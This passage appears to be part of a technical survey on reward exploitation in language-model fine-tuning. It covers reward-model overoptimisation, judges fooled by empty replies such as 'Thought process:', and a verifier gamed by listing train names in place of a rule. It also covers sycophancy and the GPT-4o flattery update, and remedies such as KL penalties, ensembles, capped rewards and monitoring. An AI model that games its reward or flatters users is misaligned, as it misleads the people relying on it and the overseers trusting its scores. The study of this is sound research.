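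The overused tokens differed between runs. In one run, the translations filled up with the word "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data and was error-free about 95% of the time. In one output, parents "have been able to conduct the campaign day". In another run, the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear often.

If a classifier has never seen very short texts, a generator trained on its scores can learn to produce them. In one summarisation task, the reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens. The classifier was arguably right about their faithfulness, since a nearly empty summary contains nothing false, but faithfulness alone was the wrong thing to reward.

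A metric can also improve while part of the output gets worse. Pang and colleagues trained a German–English translator on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and raised its test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long inputs became more and more repetitive. BLEURT scores averaged 42.7 for long translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats, and 42.3 for those with under 20%. BLEURT's training data contained very few repetitive translations, so it had few examples from which to learn to penalize repetition.

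### When people reward the wrong thing

Training can also go wrong when the reward model matches its labels well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four summaries and trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices. They then used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model against that reward model. They kept collecting choices as the GPT-2 model changed, so the reward model's training data included recent outputs.

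The model learned to copy its source text. When summarizing Reddit posts, it copied 71% of its sentences word for word, and for news articles it copied 98%. The labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

Summaries that copy from the source tend to be more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each of two datasets and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers judged accuracy by looking for copied text because that was quick. Collecting more choices from the same labellers would probably have reinforced the model's copying.

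A more extreme result in the same project came from a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the error also affected the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The task was to continue stories in a positive tone, and the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The update cannot detect such a mistake, because the reward is its only information about which texts are good.

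### How true quality rises and then falls

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring exploitation precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score counted as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

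In both cases the true score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d),$$

where R is the gain in true score and the constants α and γ differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2γ) and d = $e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$. The formulas imply that the entire gain is gone at 2 times the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

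Larger proxies and more training data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model started with a higher true score and gained less from training, but it did not exploit the proxy more.

Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score still rises with the proxy score, by a fraction

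$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the increase. With equal variances, half of the measured improvement is real, and it stays half. A decline requires errors that get worse as the texts change. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training then produces answers far longer than any it has seen.

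The large reward model replaced the human judges, so the curves can't show the kind of problem Ziegler and colleagues had, where the judges themselves prefer the wrong texts.

### Evidence from larger models

Generators still commonly exploit reward models' preferences for length and formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with people's choices. The models preferred the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with human choices.

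This preference is only partly a mistake. The reward models' preferences were closest to people's on list formatting and furthest from them on jargon and vagueness. The training data partly explain the pattern. When only one of two answers used a list, the human labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

*RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with a GPT-5 judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. In three other runs, Qwen3-8B was trained with classifier reward models, and all three resulting models scored 0.00 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They always answered in the format of a different benchmark, not the one the GSM8K instructions asked for. The classifiers had failed to enforce a simple instruction, so the scores don't show that the models had forgotten arithmetic.

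In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), training against a 3-billion-parameter judge produced very long replies, constant reaffirmation and word-for-word repetition of earlier turns. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in training. Exploiting the reward can also damage unrelated skills. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that performance on complex reasoning tasks got worse when the model exploited a learned helpfulness reward.

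Flattery is harder to spot because users often like it. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the covariance formula predicts. A model also agreed with users more often after PPO training than before.

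In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. Because the update combined several changes, the contribution of the thumbs reward is uncertain.

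OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as other replies.

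The habit also grew in replies without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to replies with it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, and some of that data came from earlier models' outputs. This resembles the loop in the first example, where each round trains on texts that the previous round shifted towards the flaw.

In the most extreme example, the judge only had to compare an answer with a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model with a reward of 1 if Qwen2.5-72B accepted its answer and 0 otherwise. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them even though they contained only openers such as "Thought process:" and no solution.

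They then submitted ten such empty replies, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, these were the rates of false acceptance:

| Judge | "Thought process:" (%) | Average over ten empty replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

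An exploit like this only has to earn more reward on average than trying to solve the problems. If a model can solve 40% of the problems and the judge accepts "Thought process:" 67% of the time, the model earns more reward by writing that opener. Exploitation is therefore more likely with weaker models and harder problems, even with the same judge.

### Probability, log-probability or logit?

A classifier that estimates the probability p that a text is good offers at least three possible rewards: p itself, log p, and the logit log(p/(1 − p)), which most classifiers compute before converting it to a probability.

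| p | log p | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

The probability p, its logarithm and its logit reward different improvements. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to p but 2.3 to both log p and the logit. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to p, about the same to log p, and 2.3 to the logit. The log-probability therefore suits tasks where the main aim is to avoid terrible texts, such as reducing toxicity. The logit keeps rewarding more confidence when the classifier is nearly certain, and at that point a higher score may reflect the classifier's quirks more than the quality of the text.

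As a plain weight on fixed texts, only p is safe. The log-probability is never positive and the logit is negative below p = 0.5, so both can leave the loss without a lower limit. Exponential weights avoid this problem. With a temperature of 1, they turn log p back into p and the logit into the odds p/(1 − p). For the flawed pattern, the effect per round is:

| Reward in the exponential | Odds multiplied by | Texts with the flaw after two rounds |
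|---|---|---|
| p | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| log p | 4.95 | 2.4% |
| Logit | 396 | 99.4% |

With the logit as the reward, a higher temperature would make patterns spread more slowly. At a temperature of about 3.7, the logit's multiplier would also be 4.95, but it would still have no upper limit, so a pattern that scored 0.9999 would spread faster than one that scored 0.99. Reward models trained on pairs of replies also produce scores with no maximum. The difference between two of their scores is the logit of the probability that the first reply is preferred.

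The ceiling on p also stops limiting the weights if the program divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. A group of replies with probabilities between 0.990 and 0.999 then gets weights as large as a group with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

Changing the scale of the reward cannot correct a classifier that is confidently wrong. Pang and colleagues used the classifier's probability as the reward, and their second classifier gave an average of 0.983 to invalid grids with no repeat in the last nine cells. Zhao and colleagues used a reward of 0 or 1. Ziegler and colleagues used the logit of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to make story continuations more positive. Without a KL penalty, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With the penalty, the text was coherent, but people preferred a model trained on human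 choices 77% of the time.

### Does the optimiser matter?

Pang and colleagues call the choice of algorithm "orthogonal" to the problem. They argue that the algorithm affects how well training reaches high rewards, while the classifier determines whether texts with high rewards are any good. They also argue that PPO would have the same problem, but they tested only REINFORCE, with two baselines that gave similar results.

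Later work mostly supports them. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and PPO produced similar true scores at the same proxy score, although PPO moved the model much further from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and found that their win rates followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance rule for best-of-n too, with a weight that depends on a reply's rank instead of its score.

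However, in Gao and colleagues' comparison, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and true score than best-of-n at first, and later reached a higher peak in true score. The choice of weight can matter far more. In one round, exponential weights on p at a temperature of 0.1 raise the flawed pattern from 0.1% to 73% of texts, while raw weights raise it to 0.5%. TailRL, which did well at finding rare fast programs, would give one flawed text in a group of 16 about 64 times the weight of each of the others, compared with 4.95 times for the raw reward.

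The choice of weighting can affect whether a flaw becomes more or less common. Suppose replies that correct the user all score 0.5, while 99% of replies that agree score 0.2 and the other 1% score 1. Agreeing replies average 0.208, so weighting by the raw score makes them rarer. Exponential weights at a temperature of 0.1 make them more common, because the rare top scores raise their average weight to 228, compared with 148 for correcting replies. Shapira and colleagues give a similar theoretical counterexample.

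How far the flaw spreads also depends on where the training texts come from. Training to convergence on a fixed dataset with raw weights stops after the first round, with the flaw in 0.5% of texts, whereas sampling new texts from the model each round keeps increasing that share. Pang and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations, without sampling from the model, would exploit the reward's errors less, and they list the choice of algorithm as a factor for future work to examine. Their claim is therefore right about whether bad texts with high rewards exist, which depends only on the classifier, but too strong about how much of the output those texts make up.

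## What limits reward exploitation, and at what cost?

Some remedies limit how far training moves the generator, and others make the reward harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that training needs both. Smaller updates don't correct a wrong score, and strong enough optimisation still exploits any errors that remain in a better reward.

### The KL penalty

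The usual way to limit movement is to charge each text for having become likelier than it was at the start. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where ρ is the starting model and β sets the price. With β = 0.1, a text that has become 100 times likelier loses 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 of reward, and one that has become half as likely gains 0.07. Averaged over the model's own replies, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from ρ. It enters the loss through the weight:

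```
log_ratio = text_logp - start_logp     # start_logp: same text, starting model
weight    = stop_gradient(reward - beta * log_ratio - baseline)
loss      = -weight * text_logp
```

On fresh samples, the update follows the gradient of the penalised objective exactly, although it appears to break the earlier rule that the reward must not depend on the model's parameters. The stop-gradient leaves out only −β times the average of ∇log π, which is zero on these samples.

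In the previous section's example, suppose that 1% of the starting model's texts are good and score 0.99, like the 0.1% that are flawed, while the rest score 0.2. Training to the optimum gives these shares:

| β | Good texts | Flawed texts | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.2% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 0.5% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 63.4% |
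| 0.1 | 88.0% | 8.8% | 3.2% |

The penalty holds back good and flawed texts by the same factor because it doesn't measure quality. It helps most when the improvements are already fairly common and the exploits are rare.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain these shares with Bayes' rule. The optimal policy is proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is also the target of exponential weighting when ρ is the data distribution. They treat ρ as the prior, the exponential as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. At β = 0.2, a score advantage of 0.79 multiplies the odds of flawed against ordinary texts by about 52, from 1:989 to about 1:19.

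On the Bayesian view, the penalty is part of the goal and not just a safeguard, because even with a perfect reward, maximising expected reward alone would leave a model that writes only the top-scoring text. But this view doesn't help with a bad classifier, since updating on faulty evidence gives a faulty posterior. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that it offers little guidance on settings such as β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end with quite different KL divergences from ρ, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

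Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever β was. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. In some of Pang and colleagues' experiments, the translator still became repetitive even with a large β, and the overused ellipses appeared at β = 0.1. That reward was a sum over tokens, so a long translation could gain far more than the penalty subtracted.

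Behaviour can also change greatly while the KL divergence stays small. If training moves all the probability onto texts that had a total probability q at the start, the divergence can be as low as log(1/q). Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 8 nats (units of natural logarithm) in one experiment, which is enough for a pattern that began in 1 in 3,000 texts to appear in all of them.

The penalty's value depends heavily on the reward, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with either a rule-based reward or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer. These are the models' true accuracies:

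| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge by writing brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty fixed this in the larger model but lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points when the reward was rule-based.

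Ackermann and colleagues' alternative penalises the squared length of the policy gradient. They reason that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the text loses the reward. Computing the penalty raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up, where generating the replies took 7.4 seconds. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour broad regions of wrong answers with high scores. A stock phrase that earns an undeserved high score from the judge on every prompt might create such a region.

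### A single round on fixed texts

Training on a fixed dataset with the raw reward as the weight limits exploitation without any penalty, because it can only reweight texts already in the dataset. At convergence, each text's probability is its probability in the data multiplied by r/Z, where r is the text's reward and Z is the dataset's average reward. If rewards never exceed 1, no text becomes more than 1/Z times as likely. For Z = 0.2, no text becomes more than 5 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the data is at most log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats.

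Each new round of sampling can multiply a reply's frequency again, which is how the flaw in the previous section's example came to dominate. Sampling also produces new texts that the classifier can misclassify, including kinds that the original model almost never produced. Stopping after one round limits exploitation, but it also prevents a rare excellent reply from becoming more than 1/Z times as common.

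Fixed data alone does not provide this protection, since exponential weights at a low temperature can spread a flaw to most texts in one round. The bound also doesn't apply to DPO and similar methods, even when they train on fixed data, because they lower the probability of the worse reply in each pair. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting such a method for length didn't stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference during offline training can increase exploitation once online training begins.

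### Stopping early

If true quality rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to save the model at intervals and keep the best version. Choosing that version requires a score that training does not optimise, since the reward may keep rising even as quality falls. The right stopping point also varies between models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that exploitation began after about 10,000 steps in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but after 1,500 to 2,500 steps in a 9-billion-parameter one.

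Early stopping may not replace a penalty, although Gao and colleagues observed a similarity between the two. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early on a set of general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a penalty won 44.2% of comparisons with reference replies, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. GPT-4.1 nano provided the stopping signal, the final verdict and the preferences for the reward model, so these win rates are not independent of one another.

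Stopping training early also gives up any real improvements that would have come later. The best-scoring of many saved models may have scored well partly by luck, so the final evaluation should use new prompts and preferably a different judge.

### Retraining the reward model

Labelling the generator's latest texts corrects the classifier errors that the generator is exploiting. In the earlier example, 1,000 texts from the starting model contain about one flawed text, while 1,000 from the third round contain about 108. If the labellers recognise the flaw, the newer sample gives the classifier far more examples of it to learn from.

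Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during training. In 71% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a model whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's texts. The two approaches worked equally well for continuing stories in a positive tone.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to k rounds of retraining. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and γ stay the same, the gain in true score is

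$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d + \gamma\log k).$$

The peak is then k times as far from the start, but at a given distance each additional round helps less than the last.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator and a large reward model in place of human labellers. When the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats, the true score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

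Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, although this takes more training each round. Restarting the generator from its original version was safer than continuing from the last one, because over-optimised generators were hard to repair, but a restart discards the previous round's training. In practice, the labels cost more than the extra training, and for translation they may require professional translators. More labels wouldn't have stopped Ziegler and colleagues' summariser from copying, since the labellers preferred the copies.

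### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Training several reward models gives a warning when they disagree. The program can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the possible rewards for one text and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

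| Combined score | Three models give 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10 | All three give 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Formula, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Formula, β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.99 |

If ordinary texts score 0.2, the formula with β = 0.1 removes nearly all of the flawed text's advantage when one model detects the flaw. No rule for combining scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found this to be the main limit of ensembles, which reduced exploitation but did not end it. Reward models built on separately pretrained networks gave better protection than those that differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their errors overlapped less, but pretraining several networks is expensive.

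Pessimism also penalises good but unusual texts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it when choosing the best of several replies, subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score. The multiple determines how many good but unfamiliar replies the method rejects.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest model alone. With larger reward models, using the average or minimum score came close to the results from pooling all the labels. Running several reward models takes more memory and computation, which WARM avoids by averaging their parameters into a single model.

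### Capped rewards

When a reward model's score has no maximum, a generator can keep gaining from ever more extreme texts. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces such a score r with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the starting model's reply to the same prompt. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new reply is better. Raising the score difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007.

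They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one pass through the data with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 then compared its replies with those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
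| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose as the scores did.

The near-zero win rates come from models trained well past their best point. Fu and colleagues report that PAR did little to improve the best saved model. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The reward also levelled off during this period, so it could be used to decide when to stop without outside evaluations. PAR had less effect with GRPO than with PPO, and a Qwen model showed no clear collapse even with raw scores.

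Some of the benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty, since shrinking all the rewards works like raising the KL coefficient, which was only 0.005 in these runs. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A cap doesn't help with confident mistakes that lie below it, as in the Sudoku experiments.

### Checkable rewards

Replacing the classifier with a program removes the errors of a learned judge, but the program still doesn't check everything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

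Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and retesting the same answer. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 mini gave no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The GPT-4 models they tested, which had not been trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, gave none.

They then trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the two test scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while the gap stayed near zero with the renaming checker. The evidence covers only one kind of puzzle, but the training comparison shows that the checker caused the shortcut.

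*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every sample. In every repeat of the experiment, training against one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward. Another checker lowered the true reward further.

But not every checker error spreads. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts one account, in which training withstands error rates of up to 20%, with others in which systematic errors cause stagnation or collapse. It argues that sharing parameters across prompts can both suppress exploitation and amplify it. An answer that a checker accepts by accident on one prompt is of little use on the next, but if a trick works on every prompt, they all reinforce it.

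*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the checker with generated inputs before training and comparing lenient and strict versions. A strict checker, however, may reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Adding a learned judge of whether a reply fulfils the request uses extra memory and computation, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out, and brings back a component that the generator can fool.

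Another option is to audit some of the accepted answers. The reward log can't replace an audit because it records a 1 for every answer that passes, right or wrong. In simple decision problems, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that corrections based on audits reduced exploitation and increased correctness.

### What to monitor

A practitioner can follow several measures on fresh samples during training:

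| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward against human ratings or an independent score | The reward rises while the other score stalls or falls | Faults that both scores share |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden rise, or a value beyond the range of earlier good runs | A common flaw that needs little movement |
| Reply length | A steady move in either direction | Exploits that leave length unchanged |
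| Repeated phrases | More repetition within replies, or one phrase spreading across prompts | Flaws with no fixed wording |

The independent score is the most important measurement and the most expensive to obtain. For tasks with checkable answers, a stricter checker can provide it, as long as its results are not used in the reward. The program estimates the KL divergence by averaging log π − log ρ over the sampled replies, using values already computed for the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing this estimate across methods, because PPO reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain.

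Length was a clear sign of reward exploitation in Fu and colleagues' tests, where every method with a win rate near zero produced replies at least twice as long as the starting model's. But an upper limit on length is not enough, because Pang and colleagues' summariser wrote two-token summaries. Pang and colleagues also measured repetition as the share of repeated three-word sequences. This share was 12% in the reference translations of long inputs, and they treated anything under 20% as acceptable.

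Counting phrases across replies can reveal a flaw before the average reward changes much. In the previous section's example, 10,000 samples contain about 10 flawed texts at the start and 240 after two rounds, when the average reward has barely moved. Ranking phrases by how much more often they appear than in the starting model's replies would put a phrase shared by the flawed texts at the top, and a person could then read the replies that contain it.

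The norm of the policy gradient is another signal that takes little compute to track, and it increased when Ackermann and colleagues' models began to fool the judge. They also found that, in a model trained on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward and no penalty, accuracy on the hardest kinds of question fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000. An overall average would partly hide this decline, because accuracy on the easiest kinds rose from 87.0% to 87.9% over the same steps.

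## Does fresh sampling beat weighted training on fixed texts?

Training once on fixed texts limits reward exploitation and avoids generating new texts throughout training. Fresh sampling is therefore worthwhile only if it produces a better model. Published comparisons usually find that it does, but they often change three things at once. For example, comparing GRPO with SFT on demonstrations changes who wrote the texts, replaces equal weights with positive and negative ones, and gives GRPO several correct replies to a problem where SFT has one.

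Experiments that vary each factor separately suggest that the source and number of training texts matter more than whether sampling continues during training. Training on a fixed dataset can work as well as fresh sampling, but in the clearest examples the texts came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why the two methods might give the same model

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) study learning from pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. An offline method such as DPO trains the text generator directly on the pairs. An online method first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to score newly sampled replies. The online method looks wasteful, because the reward model contains no information beyond the pairs and the network it started from, and sampling adds none.

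Under idealised conditions, fresh sampling and weighted training on fixed texts provably give the same policy. Both treat the difference between two replies' rewards as the log-odds that people prefer the first.

The online route finds the reward r that best fits the pairs, then finds the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy. That policy is proportional to $e^{r}$. The offline route replaces r with log π and fits π directly. If the reward and policy networks can represent the same functions, the best-fitting r equals log π up to a constant, so both routes give the same policy.

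In the toy example, suppose people prefer C to B two thirds of the time, B to A two thirds of the time, and C to A four fifths of the time. The reward model learns rewards of 0, log 2 and log 4 for A, B and C, so the online policy has probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Fitting the probabilities directly gives the same answer, because C must be twice as likely as B and B twice as likely as A.

The information argument applies only when the reward model learns from the same pairs. If a checker or a person scores the new replies, those scores are new information.

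### Summaries from the model and summaries from the dataset

In practice, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for both methods. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones:

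| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model (%) | Win rate, 2.8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2 | not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online and offline DPO use the same loss, and a round of online DPO takes as many steps as a pass of offline DPO, so the gap between them must come from the training pairs. Each online round uses one stored batch of summaries instead of drawing new samples at every step. The results are therefore evidence for training on the model's own texts, but they don't test continuous sampling.

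Another experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* supports this reading. It replaced the human-labelled pairs with the 1.4B SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then reached a win rate of 56.8% and online DPO 58.8%, so the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the source of the summaries in the dataset. A round of online DPO on top of the offline model raised its win rate to 65.2%, so sampling again still helped. GPT-4o was both labeller and judge, which may have inflated all three figures.

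### Checking can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a text is often simpler than writing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier than filling it in. A reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas offline training searches all policies.

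Some of the evidence is indirect. Reward models much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the generator's size. On held-out pairs, a 1.4B reward model gave people's choices an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for a DPO-trained policy used as a reward model. Nearly tripling the number of online training prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier.

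The paper also tests two tasks where checking should be no easier than writing. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and a round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Anyone who knew the reference well enough to judge by it could copy it. Online training barely changed the overlap score, from 0.354 to 0.352.

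The explanation correctly predicted both results, but other explanations would have predicted them too. A reward model that isn't given the reference may just estimate overlap poorly, and more samples may help little when summaries are only two words long.

### How many correct replies each method sees

Reinforcement learning with eight replies per problem trains on far more text than SFT with one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. The score was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after GRPO. SFT gave these results:

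| Who wrote the SFT data | One correct reply per problem | As many replies as GRPO used |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger 14B model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

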